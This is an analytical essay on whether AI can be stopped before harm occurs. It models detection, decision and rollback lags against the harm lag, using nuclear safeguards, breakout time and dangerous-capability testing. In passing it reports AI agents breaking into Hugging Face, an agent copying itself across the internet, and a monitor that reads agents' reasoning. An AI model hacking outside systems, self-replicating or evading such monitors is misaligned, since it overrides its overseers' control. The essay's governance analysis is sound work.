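# Detection lag and harm lag: judging the claim that AI can be stopped in time

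## The claim that AI can be halted later, and what it assumes

AI companies release new models every few months, and nobody knows everything a model can do until people have used it for a while. Some researchers and company heads fear that a future model will cause a disaster, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon or by acting on its own against the people who run it. Some of them want to slow or stop development before such a model exists. Others would continue because they think people can always halt AI later if it proves dangerous.

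Continuing with AI for now lets people keep a useful technology that may never prove dangerous, and whoever eventually has to act will know far more than anyone does now. But the argument for waiting works only if someone notices the danger, someone decides to act on it, and the system goes out of use, all before it is too late to prevent the harm.

### What there would be to halt

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. Its weights are the numbers that make up the trained model, and whoever has them can run and alter the model. The meaning of "halting" therefore depends on who has the weights. A hosted model runs only on computers that its developer or the developer's partners control. Customers send requests over the internet, and the developer can stop answering them. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot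 recall those copies.

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm. Jonas Schuett, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, explained the method in a Marketplace interview, *You realized the AI you're creating may be dangerous. Now what?* (2023). To test whether a model could copy itself and acquire resources, testers split that ability into small tasks, such as opening a bitcoin wallet or solving a Captcha, and try to make the model do each one. Schuett acknowledged that the result was "somewhat subjective", that only a few dozen people could run such tests at the time, and that the tests did not cover every ability people worried about.

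### Who makes the claim

OpenAI holds a version of this claim that it calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system, watching what goes wrong, fixing it, and applying the lessons to the next one. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the company as saying that it used to expect artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people across the board, to arrive in one jump. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, and thinks developers can learn from each how to make the next one safe. On this view, OpenAI was too careful in 2019 when it held back GPT-2, an early language model. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* reports that the company now calls that decision "outsized caution". Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, disagrees, arguing that GPT-2's gradual release was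 already iterative deployment. So people who agree on going step by step can still disagree considerably about how small the steps should be.

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, which OpenAI published in July 2026, describes a successful pause. A limited group inside the company was using a model trained for long tasks, and the model failed in ways that the tests before deployment had not caught. OpenAI paused access, used what it had learned to build new tests and better monitoring, and then restored limited access. This is about the best evidence that AI can be halted later, but the pause was easy because the users were few and the company could cut them off. Also in July, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, an outside company whose platform people use to share AI models.

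Schuett's version is a conditional pause, a commitment to stop development if a stated sign of danger appears. Developers would run specific tests, and only a model that failed them would trigger a pause. Schuett wanted the pause to bind every frontier developer at once, because a competitor's model would probably have much the same abilities. He preferred government enforcement to promises, and noted that an agreement among competing companies to pause together might break antitrust law.

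A government could halt AI itself. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the leading developers, proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the United States treat frontier models as it treats aircraft, with compulsory outside testing and a power to block or reverse the release of a model that fails. He accepted that much harsher rules might become necessary, perhaps soon, but wrote of them, "I don't think we should get ahead of ourselves." He seems to have become less confident about waiting over the summer. By September, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), he was calling for slower development and worrying that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could take over the entire internet.

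President Donald Trump has made the simplest version of the claim. Asked in April 2026 whether government should have a "kill switch" for AI, he answered "There should be", according to Reuters' *Trump backs government AI safeguards in banking system, acknowledges risks* (2026). In September he said that we will "always have something to stop them", which he described as "a little gear", in remarks quoted in Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. He also posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and that his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing bad things. The claim about Anthropic has some basis, as ABC News notes that the government temporarily banned one of the company's more advanced models.

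Axios points out that a powerful AI system runs across many computers, so no single switch can turn it off. Companies are building partial substitutes. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells a product that lets an operator halt anything from one request to a whole company's account by blocking the credentials an agent needs. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed in 2024 that advanced chips should run only with a valid licence. This might stop copies outside the developer's control, but only if the countries with access to such chips agreed to put the licensing mechanism in all the chips.

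### What every version assumes

An invented food recall illustrates the three lags involved in stopping a danger. On 1 March a dairy ships cheese from a contaminated vat. The bacterium takes a week to make anyone ill, and a laboratory traces the first cases to the dairy on 13 March. The detection lag, the time from when a danger first exists to when someone able to act recognises it, is 12 days. The dairy and the food agency argue over the laboratory result and order a recall on 15 March, so the decision lag is 2 days. Shops clear their shelves that afternoon, but the last household does not throw out its cheese until 21 March. The rollback lag, the time from the order to stop until everything that matters is out of use, is 6 days. The total stopping time is 20 days.

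By 11 March, people have eaten so much of the cheese that a hundred of them will fall ill whatever anybody does. That date is the point of no return for a hundred illnesses, so the harm lag, also counted from 1 March, is 10 days. Nobody notices at the time because hardly anyone is ill yet, and the recall comes ten days too late to prevent the hundred illnesses.

Small changes to this example can change the conclusion. If the dairy swabbed its vats every evening and found the bacterium after one day, the stopping time would drop to 9 days and the recall would succeed, but only just. If the harm were five hundred illnesses, with a point of no return on 30 March, even the slow recall would be in time. If some customers had resold their cheese at street markets, nobody could say when the rollback was complete.

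Anyone who says "we can halt it later" is assuming that people will see the danger early, that the harm will come slowly, and that they can withdraw the system quickly. One of these can partly make up for another, since a harm that takes decades to build leaves time for years of argument. OpenAI's approach needs failures to appear while few people have the model, and to be small when they do. Schuett's and Amodei's approaches need a test that catches the danger, and then enough time for companies or officials to act on the result. Trump's gear would only speed up the withdrawal, and somebody would still have to know when to use it and be willing to do so.

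For AI, the lags can vary widely between cases. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI set up an AI monitor that reads its agents' written reasoning and alerts staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous. According to Axios, staff must then pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This decision lag is very short, but it applies where the people on duty have the authority to act and the agents run on systems the company can reach. Amodei estimates that Congress can take several years to act. Schuett's 2023 example of a point of no return is an agent that copies itself across the internet like a virus, which might become extremely costly to shut down, and at some point impossible.

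### Collingridge: knowledge comes as control goes

The best-known form of this worry predates AI and comes from *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), by David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology. He argued, according to Croy's *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996), that people can avoid a technology's bad effects only if they know that the effects exist or are coming and can still change the technology. He thought that one of these conditions was usually missing. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes him: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". Once the need is plain, he believed, change has become expensive and slow. His example was the car. In 1908 people could easily have changed how they designed and used cars, but nobody could foresee the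 air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. Seventy years later everyone could see both, but so many other technologies depended on the car that changing it meant changing them too.

The two conditions are hard to meet together because, as the law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains, a technology's effects become evident only as people deploy it, scale it up and build it into their economic and social life. This complicates iterative deployment, since the developer learns something from each release but also gains customers who will object to a withdrawal.

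Collingridge's dilemma is not always a reason to act early. Amodei cites it to explain why Anthropic asked only for transparency laws at first. He argues that the exact form of the risks was so unclear in 2023 and 2024 that stricter rules would probably have missed the risks that mattered. The dilemma fairly supports both acting early and delaying stricter rules.

Collingridge's own response to the dilemma was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that a mistake "can be discovered quickly and cheaply", does little damage in the meantime, and can be put right fast. The claim that AI can be halted later assumes almost the same conditions, but Collingridge thought people had to design for them and pay for them, often heavily. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that later writers cite the dilemma much more than they engage with the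 rest of his work, which includes advice on keeping several technical options open and on managing entrenchment, the process by which a technology becomes too embedded to change.

Croy's main objection is that if nobody can predict a new technology's effects, nobody can tell how much correctability is worth the sacrifice either, since the mistakes might turn out to be trivial. He thinks ignorance comes in degrees. People could foresee the effects of an electric car in 1990 far better than those of any car in 1908. AI looks closer to the electric car. By Amodei's account, Anthropic could already see in 2023 that models might one day help to make biological weapons or act autonomously in harmful ways, though it could not see how the risks would appear or how best to test for them. That is enough knowledge to justify sacrificing something for some ability to stop AI, even if it does not settle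 how much of that ability is worth having.

### Iklé: detection is not a response

Collingridge's dilemma is about whether people know of a harm and whether they are still able to stop it. Fred Iklé, a strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, asked what people do once they know. Around 1960, the debate over a nuclear test ban was largely about whether inspectors could detect a secret test. In a January 1961 article, "After Detection—What?", Iklé replied that "detecting violations is not enough". He argued that a government that expects to "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction" will cheat even if it is almost certain to be caught. Roberts (2001) quotes the passage at length in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*.

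Iklé had already reviewed the possible reactions to a violation, from world opinion up to military measures, in a research memorandum, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), and he expected little from most of them. World opinion against a violator fades quickly, and the injured country may not want to endanger other policies that seem more important than punishing a past violation. Iklé used the phrase "heads you lose, tails we're even" for the case where the injured country merely restores the military balance that held before the treaty, which leaves the violator no worse off for having tried.

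The parallel with AI is loose, because Iklé wanted to deter deliberate cheats, and a company that finds a fault in its own model is not cheating. But the decision lag, the gap between recognising a danger and acting on it, applies to both cases, as do the reasons it can grow. Looking back after forty years, Roberts was less gloomy than Iklé about some of this. Governments had by then built inspection bodies and learned more about sanctions. The American negotiator Robert Gallucci credited sanctions with helping to move North Korea in the 1990s, though the country tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006. Roberts also described a source of delay that Iklé had not foreseen, which was disagreement over the evidence. The Reagan administration failed to convince many allies that the Soviet Union and its proxies were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. Roberts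 suspected that other governments sometimes found it more convenient to dispute American evidence than to act on it.

Something similar happened with AI in 2026. The Hugging Face attack was public knowledge, and Amodei, OpenAI head Sam Altman and Trump had all heard about it. Two months later, Amodei and Altman were asking for a slower pace and more help from government, while Trump was posting that AI "destroying Humanity" was a hoax.

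### What a reader has to estimate

Judging a claim that AI can be halted in time starts with naming the harm, because the point of no return differs from one harm to another. The reader can then compare the stopping time with the harm lag. For detection, the reader needs to estimate how long a dangerous capability exists before tests find it and, if tests miss it, how long a model misbehaves in use before anyone notices. The reader also needs to estimate the harm lag and any time a developer gains by staged release, which means giving a model to a few users first and widening access in steps. Stopping a hosted model also takes time, so the reader needs to know how long it takes to order and complete its withdrawal, and what can still be done if copies of the weights are on computers that nobody can reach. Past recalls and bans show whether such estimates are realistic. The reader needs these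 estimates before asking when to stop.

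## Writing the claim as a comparison of times

Before anyone can check a claim that AI can be stopped in time, they have to specify which harm it is about, which event the time is measured from, when stopping would be too late, and what counts as stopped. Trump's "little gear" leaves all four unspecified.

### Four things to settle

The harm has to be specific enough that somebody could say when it became unavoidable. "A cyber disaster" is too vague, but "criminals use this model to shut down a hospital network for more than a day" is specific enough. The worst outcomes must be specified too. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes human extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which people survive, perhaps in comfort, but lose any real influence over the future. Disempowerment need not begin with a disaster.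 People could hand over one decision after another for years, so a reader may only be able to give its point of no return as a range of years.

Measuring these times is harder than one might expect. In an invented case, a company finishes training a hosted model on 1 January that can find and exploit flaws in hospital software. It releases the model on 1 March. By 15 March, criminals have used it to write an attack program that runs without the model, so cutting off their access no longer protects the hospitals. The company notices the misuse on 10 March, decides on 14 March to withdraw the model, and finishes cutting off its customers on 20 March.

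The harm lag is 73 days and the stopping time is 78 days if both are counted from the end of training, or 14 and 19 days if both are counted from release. The stop is five days late either way, so the starting date does not change the verdict as long as both counts use the same one. Someone who counts the stopping time from release (19 days) but the harm lag from the end of training (73 days) will wrongly conclude that there is plenty of time. The end of training is the better starting date here because a thief could steal the weights, or an employee could misuse the model, before any customer has it.

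The point of no return is 15 March even if the hospitals' computers keep working until May. Anyone who dates it by the visible damage will overestimate the harm lag by weeks.

Companies often respond to a harmful incident without stopping the system. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of how often anyone halts harmful AI and who does it, started from 1,400 recorded incidents and set aside 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm. It does not count an apology, an internal review, a later patch or a lawsuit as a halt. For example, it classifies the fatal 2016 crash of a Tesla on Autopilot as a case with no halt. The study also found that the halted systems rarely differed from the rest in their technology. When a system was halted, some institution usually had both the authority and the opportunity to act.

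*CENTRY* (2026), a mathematical model for monitoring AI risk, uses a stricter definition, under which a danger is contained only when a measure of excess risk has fallen back below a set tolerance. By that standard, withdrawing the hospital model on 20 March would not contain the danger, because the criminals' program still works. The weaker definition is enough for the claim "we can switch the model off", but "we can prevent the harm" requires something close to the stricter one.

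### The condition

With those four things settled, the stop comes in time if

**detection lag + decision lag + rollback lag < harm lag.**

Counting from the end of training, the left side for the hospital model is 68 + 4 + 6 = 78 days and the right side is 73 days.

It often helps to move the last two lags to the other side, which gives the latest date on which noticing the danger would still do any good. The company needed ten days to decide and withdraw, so it had to notice by 5 March. Engineers who protect nuclear sites from thieves and saboteurs reason in the same way. Sandia National Laboratories' *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2007), a training text, compares the time guards need to respond with the time an intruder still needs to finish. It calls the last sensor that leaves the guards enough time the critical detection point. An alarm from any sensor beyond that point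 adds nothing to the calculated chance of interrupting the intruder, however reliable the sensor is. The text also treats the chance that the guards arrive in time and the chance that they then win as separate, and multiplies the two. Similarly, a company can act in time but still fail to stop the danger if it withdraws the model incompletely.

### Why typical values mislead

Suppose that stopping a certain kind of danger typically takes 12 days and the harm typically takes 14 to become unavoidable. The typical margin is two days, but both times vary from case to case, and the stop fails whenever the harm becomes unavoidable first.

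To quantify this, we can model the stopping time and the harm lag as independent and lognormal, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve. A lognormal distribution suits delays because its values are never negative and are sometimes very large. For example, a withdrawal that normally takes a week might take two months. We assume a median of 12 days for the stopping time and 14 days for the harm lag, with a log standard deviation of 1 for each. About two thirds of stopping times then fall between 4 and 33 days.

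The stop is late when the logarithm of the stopping time exceeds the logarithm of the harm lag. The difference between the two logarithms is normal, with a mean of ln(12/14) = −0.154 and a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²) = 1.414. Zero is only 0.109 standard deviations above that mean, so the difference is positive, and the stop too late, about 46% of the time, even though the median stopping time is two days shorter than the median harm lag.

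For the stop to succeed 95% of the time, zero must lie 1.645 standard deviations above the mean. The median harm lag must then be e^(1.645 × 1.414) ≈ 10 times the median stopping time. If a company typically takes 12 days to stop the AI, the harm would typically have to take about four months to occur.

The required margin depends heavily on how predictable the two times are:

| Log standard deviation of each time | Two thirds of cases lie within this factor of the median | Stop too late, with medians of 12 and 14 days | Harm lag needed for 95% success, as a multiple of stopping time |
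|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.3 | 33% | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 41% | 3.2 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 46% | 10 |

A developer can therefore improve its chances considerably by making its response more predictable, for instance by rehearsing withdrawals, even if the typical response gets no faster. It has much less influence over how predictable the harm is.

The tenfold margin also assumes that the harm lag and the stopping time are independent. If people notice fast-moving harms sooner, the two times are positively correlated and the margin can be smaller. With a correlation of 0.5 between their logarithms, the harm lag needs to be about five times the stopping time instead of ten. If fast-moving harms are better hidden, the correlation is negative, and at −0.5 the multiple rises to about seventeen.

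Adding the medians of the three lags also does not give the median of their total. If each lag has a median of 4 days and a log standard deviation of 1, and they are independent, the median of their sum is about 16 days, not 12, because one of the three is often unusually long. Means do add, and *CENTRY* uses this to split the expected time to containment into the time before detection and the time after it. That split helps identify the bottleneck, but comparing two means still does not give the chance of being late.

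*EASI* (Bennett, 1977) uses this kind of calculation to estimate the probability that a security system responds in time to interrupt an intruder, and the method is simple enough for a hand-held programmable calculator. According to Sandia National Laboratories, it uses a mean and a standard deviation for both the intruder's delays and the guards' response time, along with the probability that each sensor detects the intruder. An estimate for AI also needs a probability of detection, because a danger that nobody ever notices has an infinite detection lag. If people notice 90% of dangers and stop 95% of those in time, they stop about 86% overall.

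If AI keeps producing new dangers, a 95% chance of stopping each one in time leaves a much lower chance of stopping them all. For twenty independent dangers, that chance is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. To have a 95% chance of stopping all twenty, people would need a success rate of about 99.7% on each one, and in the lognormal example the harm lag would have to be about fifty times the stopping time. Sandia's engineers use the intruder's route that gives the defenders the lowest chance of success, instead of multiplying across routes, because a thief uses only one. Multiplying is fairer for AI because its dangers can all occur.

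The dangers would not be independent, though, because the same company, monitoring team or legislature would handle many of them, and whatever makes it fast or slow would affect them all. This raises the chance of stopping all twenty above 36%, but it also makes it more likely that several stops fail together.

### Growth during the delay

A danger may also be larger by the time the stop takes effect than it was when it first appeared. A quantity that doubles every d months is 2 times its original size after d months, 4 times after 2d, and so on. A delay of L months contains L/d doublings, so over the delay the quantity grows by a factor of

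**2^(L/d).**

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months for the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes in half of its attempts. At this rate, the time horizon grows by a factor of about 1.2 in one month, 3.2 in six months (1.67 doublings) and ten in a year. If someone becomes worried about models that can handle eight-hour tasks and takes six months to act, the latest models will handle tasks of about 25 hours by then.

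Growth compounds over successive delays. If it takes three months to detect a problem and three more to decide what to do, growth of about 1.8 times during each delay becomes about 3.2 times over the six months. Anyone choosing a trigger for a pause therefore has to set it below the level they fear.

The doubling time seems fairly robust. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long each task takes a human, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If the doubling time were 10% shorter or longer, the time horizon would grow by a factor of between about 2.9 and 3.6 over six months.

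It is harder to say what the growth means for safety. A model with three times the time horizon is not necessarily three times as dangerous, and other quantities, such as the number of people using a model, have their own doubling times. The formula also fails once growth levels off. Sienicki and Sienicki add that control can still be adequate when capability grows faster than people's ability to control it, because there may be a comfortable margin to begin with. In that case, we need to estimate how long the margin lasts.

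### How nuclear inspectors set their deadlines

Nuclear inspectors have used this comparison for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses into weapons. Its inspectors need to discover missing material before a country can turn it into a bomb, so the agency bases its inspection schedule on how long that would take.

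The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines conversion time as the time needed to turn a given material into the metal parts of a nuclear explosive. The estimates in the 2022 edition of its safeguards glossary assume that a country that cheats has already built every facility it needs, tested its processes with substitute materials, and made and tested the non-nuclear parts of the weapon. They leave out the time needed to transport the material and assemble the device. The relevant amounts are 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, roughly what a country would need for one bomb after allowing for waste. For less enriched uranium, the amount is 75 kg of uranium-235.

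The agency then sets goals for how soon its inspections should detect a sudden diversion. The 2001 edition of the IAEA's glossary gives these for countries where it has not yet ruled out undeclared nuclear activity:

| Starting material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in unirradiated compounds or mixtures | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
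| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium, and thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

Under the table's goals, inspectors sensibly look most often at the material a cheat could use soonest, but the goals are lenient. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, quotes the agency's own rule that detection time "should correspond approximately to estimated conversion times", and points out that the one-month goal is much longer than the conversion time of 7 to 10 days. He thinks 7 to 10 days is realistic, because he estimates that Los Alamos made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less.

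Cochran's other complaint, which matters more for AI, is that even if inspectors met a goal of 7 to 10 days, there would not be time for the agency's staff to write their report and get it through the board to the UN Security Council, let alone for diplomatic pressure to work. A detection goal equal to the conversion time allows detection to take up the whole harm lag, leaving no time for decision and rollback. He adds that limited resources and resistance from member countries keep inspections less frequent than the goals imply.

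In the agency's defence, its assumptions are close to the worst case, and many countries would need far longer. Safeguards are also meant to deter, and a government that expects inspectors to catch it may never try. By Iklé's argument, though, that depends on what the government expects to happen after it is caught.

The agency does at least attach probabilities to its work. The 2001 glossary gives 90% as a "high" chance of detecting a diversion by accounting for material, and 20% as a "low" one. The agency usually limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% or less, since inspectors have to investigate every apparent loss. AI developers face the same trade-off, because a monitor that raises the alarm on weaker evidence shortens the detection lag but causes more false alarms, which may slow the decision.

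U.S. law requires the margin that the agency's goals leave out. The U.S. Code's *Subsequent arrangements* section covers requests by other countries to reprocess nuclear material from the United States, a process that separates out plutonium. Before approving certain new arrangements, the Secretary of Energy must judge that they will not significantly increase the risk of proliferation. The foremost consideration is whether the United States would have "timely warning" of any diversion "well in advance" of the time the country could make a bomb. The words "well in advance" leave room for a response, but the passage doesn't specify how much. *U.S. Law, Advance Consents for Reprocessing and the "Timely Warning" Standard* (Greenberg, 2019) describes how the standard was systematically dismantled in practice between 1978 and 1996, even though it remained in law.

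### Breakout time and the choice of end point

Breakout time, a better-known measure similar to conversion time, is the time a country would need to produce enough weapons-grade material for one nuclear bomb. *Timing bombs and the temporal dynamics of Iranian nuclear security* traces the measure to the negotiations over Iran's nuclear programme. Before an interim deal in 2013, Iran's breakout time was about two to three months, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020). The full agreement of 2015 raised it to about a year by capping Iran's centrifuges and uranium stockpile. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran began exceeding its limits in 2019. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) reports that by May 2025 American defence intelligence put the time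 at "probably less than one week".

A longer breakout time was meant to give other governments time to respond, but people disagreed about how much they needed. Einhorn, a former American official quoted in Iran International's *US Officials*, thought six months would be enough to respond to an open breakout, by military means if necessary. The Jewish Institute for National Security of America, an advocacy group, warned that less than two months might be too short to detect a breakout and respond effectively (JINSA 2022). Negotiators had little control over how fast their own governments would react, so they worked on lengthening the harm lag instead. AI developers can sometimes do the same, for example by limiting what a model can access.

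The measure also shows how much depends on the end point, since having the material for a bomb is not the same as having a bomb. Before the strikes on Iran in June 2025, American intelligence thought Iran would need nine months to build a whole weapon, according to Slattery, Landay and Banco (2026), in *US Intelligence Indicates Limited New Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program, Sources Say*. A response that took two months would come far too late if the end point is the material, but in good time if it is the finished weapon. Which end point to use depends on whether a response can still work once the material exists. The Arms Control Association says it can, but admits that the later steps are easier to hide. Breakout is therefore a cautious estimate of the point of no return, not a forecast of when Iran will have a bomb.

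A short breakout time also doesn't mean that a country is about to act. Iran's fell from about a year to between three and six months between May 2019 and June 2020, yet the Arms Control Association saw no sign that it had decided to build a bomb. The estimate could also understate the danger. The Congressional Research Service notes that the one-year figure assumed Iran would use its declared facilities, although the American government thought Iran more likely to use secret ones. Similarly, a company's estimate of how quickly it could stop the model it is watching doesn't cover a copy held by somebody else.

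### When harm comes by degrees

A reasonable objection is that a single inequality is too simple because it allows only two answers. The cheese recall finished too late to prevent a hundred illnesses but in time to prevent five hundred, so whether it worked depends on which number one picks. The inequality also leaves out that some harms are reversible and that people improve their defences while a danger develops.

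The remedy is to ask, for each of several dates, how much harm would become unavoidable if the stop took effect by then. In another invented case, fraudsters use a hosted model to empty bank accounts. They steal $1 million in the first ten days, and the amount stolen doubles in each ten-day period after that. Withdrawing the model would end the fraud at once. The banks may find a way to block most of the fraud from day 30, which would cut losses to $1 million every ten days. They may also recover half of the stolen money.

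| Stop takes effect by | Total stolen, no defence | Total stolen, banks block most fraud from day 30 | Lasting loss if banks also recover half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 10 | $1 million | $1 million | $0.5 million |
| Day 20 | $3 million | $3 million | $1.5 million |
| Day 40 | $15 million | $8 million | $4 million |
| Day 60 | $63 million | $10 million | $5 million |

Without the banks' defence, stopping on day 60 instead of day 20 costs an extra $60 million. With it, the delay costs $7 million, or $3.5 million if the banks recover half. How much each further delay costs matters more here than whether the AI can be stopped "in time".

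The comparison can also include uncertainty about the stopping time. Suppose the stop has a 50% chance of taking effect by day 20, a 30% chance of taking until day 40, and a 20% chance of taking until day 60. Without the defence, the expected loss is 0.5 × 3 + 0.3 × 15 + 0.2 × 63 = $18.6 million. The slowest case is the least likely but accounts for about two thirds of that loss. If the banks block most of the fraud, the expected loss falls to $5.9 million, and the slowest case accounts for a third of it. An estimate based on the typical response, which is over by day 20, would put the loss at $3 million with or without the defence.

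The objection is right about many harms, and for those it can favour waiting. But *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) warns that as businesses and critical systems come to depend more on AI, the time available for intervention may shrink and the possible consequences may spread. Anyone who counts on defences improving should say which defence, by what date, and how much harm it would prevent, as the invented banks do.

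The objection is much weaker for harms that are sudden and irreversible. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that stopping an AI system prevents further damage but doesn't undo the effects it has already had. They also distinguish between catastrophes civilisation could recover from and those that would make recovery permanently impossible. If a model gives someone a working recipe for a pathogen, withdrawing the model the next day does little to stop that person, though it may still stop the next one. In a table like the one above, nearly all the harm would appear between two neighbouring rows. The original inequality is then a good approximation, and it is more useful to find out where that jump occurs.

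## Estimating how late tests find a dangerous capability

The detection lag is the hardest of the three lags to estimate, because nobody can date the start of a danger they haven't noticed. Developers discover dangers either through tests or through problems that arise once people use a model. Tests are better because they can come before any harm, and occasionally before the danger itself.

A test gives lead time when it measures a milder ability that usually appears before the dangerous one. For example, under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic would rule out that a model could do all the work of one of its entry-level researchers if the model could not do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. By early 2026, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, the best model measured, Claude Opus 4.5, succeeded about half the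 time on software tasks of about five hours. That February, Anthropic judged that the newer Claude Opus 4.6 was still below the entry-level threshold. But it acknowledged that this was becoming harder to establish without subjective judgments, and that it had had the same difficulty with Opus 4.5. Anthropic began to have trouble ruling out the serious ability at almost the same time as the milder one appeared, so the lead time was short.

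If the tests find an ability only after a model already has it, there is a lag instead.

### The mathematics of imperfect tests

In *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) worked out how long the detection lag should be under simple assumptions. They place all dangers on a single scale and assume that each test looks for one level of danger. An AI system at level 6 can never show the abilities of level 7, but a test for level 5 may miss an ability the system has. Test sensitivity is the rate per level of the scale at which tests detect dangers. The testers' estimate is the highest level any test has detected. Since the equations leave out false alarms, this estimate is a lower bound, and the true level is probably higher.

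Suppose the sensitivity has the same value, k, at every level. If the true level is y, the chance that the tests have found nothing above some lower level a is

**e^(−k(y − a)).**

If the sensitivity varies, the area under the sensitivity curve between a and y replaces k(y − a). On average, the estimate falls short of the true level by about 1/k. The chance that testers have noticed AI crossing a threshold is one minus the expression above, with a set to the threshold. This chance is zero at the moment of crossing and rises as AI becomes more dangerous, so testers who look only for the dangerous level itself will always find it late or not at all.

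In a small example, the scale runs from 0 to 10, AI becomes unacceptably dangerous at level 5 and advances one level every three months, and k is 1. The last column of the table shows what happens if the testers have few tests for anything above level 6, so k drops to 0.1 there.

| Time since AI reached level 5 | True level | Chance of having noticed, even testing | Chance of having noticed, few tests above level 6 |
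|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6 | 63% | 63% |
| 6 months | 7 | 86% | 67% |
| 15 months | 10 | 99% | 75% |

With evenly spread tests, the average lag is about three months. With few tests above level 6, a quarter of crossings remain unnoticed even at the top of the scale, but the average lag for those that testers notice is only about 2.4 months. A company that judged its tests by the lag for the dangers they had found would therefore wrongly prefer the second set.

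The company can gain lead time by raising the alarm at a lower level. If it acts as soon as a test detects level 4 or above, it has a 63% chance of acting before AI reaches level 5. Acting at level 3 raises the chance to 86%, and at level 2 to 95%. But if it acted at level 2, the company would stop on average about six months before the danger arrived.

Bova and colleagues chose their own illustrative numbers, with danger rising by one level per time step. Highly sensitive tests took half a step on average to detect that danger had crossed the threshold. Tests a quarter as sensitive took 1.5 steps, and a little under 10% of the time they never detected the crossing. If sensitivity collapsed just above the threshold, as it might if testers ran out of money for harder tests, the more sensitive tests missed the crossing about 10% of the time and the less sensitive ones 40%. If it collapsed below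 the threshold, both missed the crossing more than 80% of the time.

They also simulated a market in which competition reduces spending on new tests. The estimates of danger improve at first, because early spending has paid for tests of dangers that have not arrived yet. Then AI advances beyond what those tests can measure, and the estimates develop a large error just past the threshold. A company in this market could therefore have an excellent record of estimating danger until it reached the threshold, where accuracy matters.

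They advise dividing a testing budget between dangers close to the present level and much more severe ones. If testers look only slightly ahead, each estimate builds on the last one and errors accumulate. Testers who look only for a distant threshold do not see AI approaching it, and may cut their budget because nothing seems to be happening.

The equations are more useful for showing these patterns than for producing any particular number. Bova and colleagues could not infer the sensitivity of real tests from published evaluations, and they expect the greatest risks to come from several abilities in combination, which do not fit well on one scale. The lag in their equations also leaves out ordinary delays, such as the time between tests, the time it takes to run them, and the time developers take to agree on what the results mean.

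### How often developers test

If a company tests every six months and a new ability can appear at any time, the ability will go untested for three months on average and six at most.

Anthropic has changed its testing policy considerably since the first version, in which it promised tests every three months and also after every fourfold increase in effective compute (Anthropic, 2023). Effective compute is roughly the computing power a developer would need to train an equally good model without any improvement in methods. The company worried that a model could go from harmless to dangerous between two tests, so it aimed to make its tests trigger early, with a safety buffer of a sixfold increase in effective compute.

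Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 600 units of effective compute. With the buffer, the tests should raise the alarm from 100 units upwards. In the worst case, a model gets the all-clear at 99 units and is next tested at 396, which sets off the alarm. The company then has to finish its tests before effective compute grows by another factor of about 1.5 and reaches 600. At ninefold growth a year, a rate that Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) uses as an illustration, that takes about ten weeks, though a single large training run might get there faster.

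The 2023 policy relied heavily on this buffer. If a model already on sale turned out to be more capable than the tests had shown, Anthropic would stop selling it to new customers and look for serious risks among existing customers. Anthropic expected the buffer would usually make a full withdrawal unnecessary.

A year later, Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer. It had found that its tests in one area were not designed to establish such a buffer, and that its methods could not predict one with any confidence. It considered the risk minimal while abilities were improving smoothly. It had also finished its latest round of tests three days late because its teams were still refining their methods. In the new version, Anthropic kept the fourfold trigger but extended the interval from three months to six, arguing that the shorter interval pushed teams to test often rather than well.

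That may have been a good trade. Going from three months to six adds six weeks to the average wait. In the example above, if the extra time let testers raise k from 0.5 to 1, the average lag would fall by about one level, or three months.

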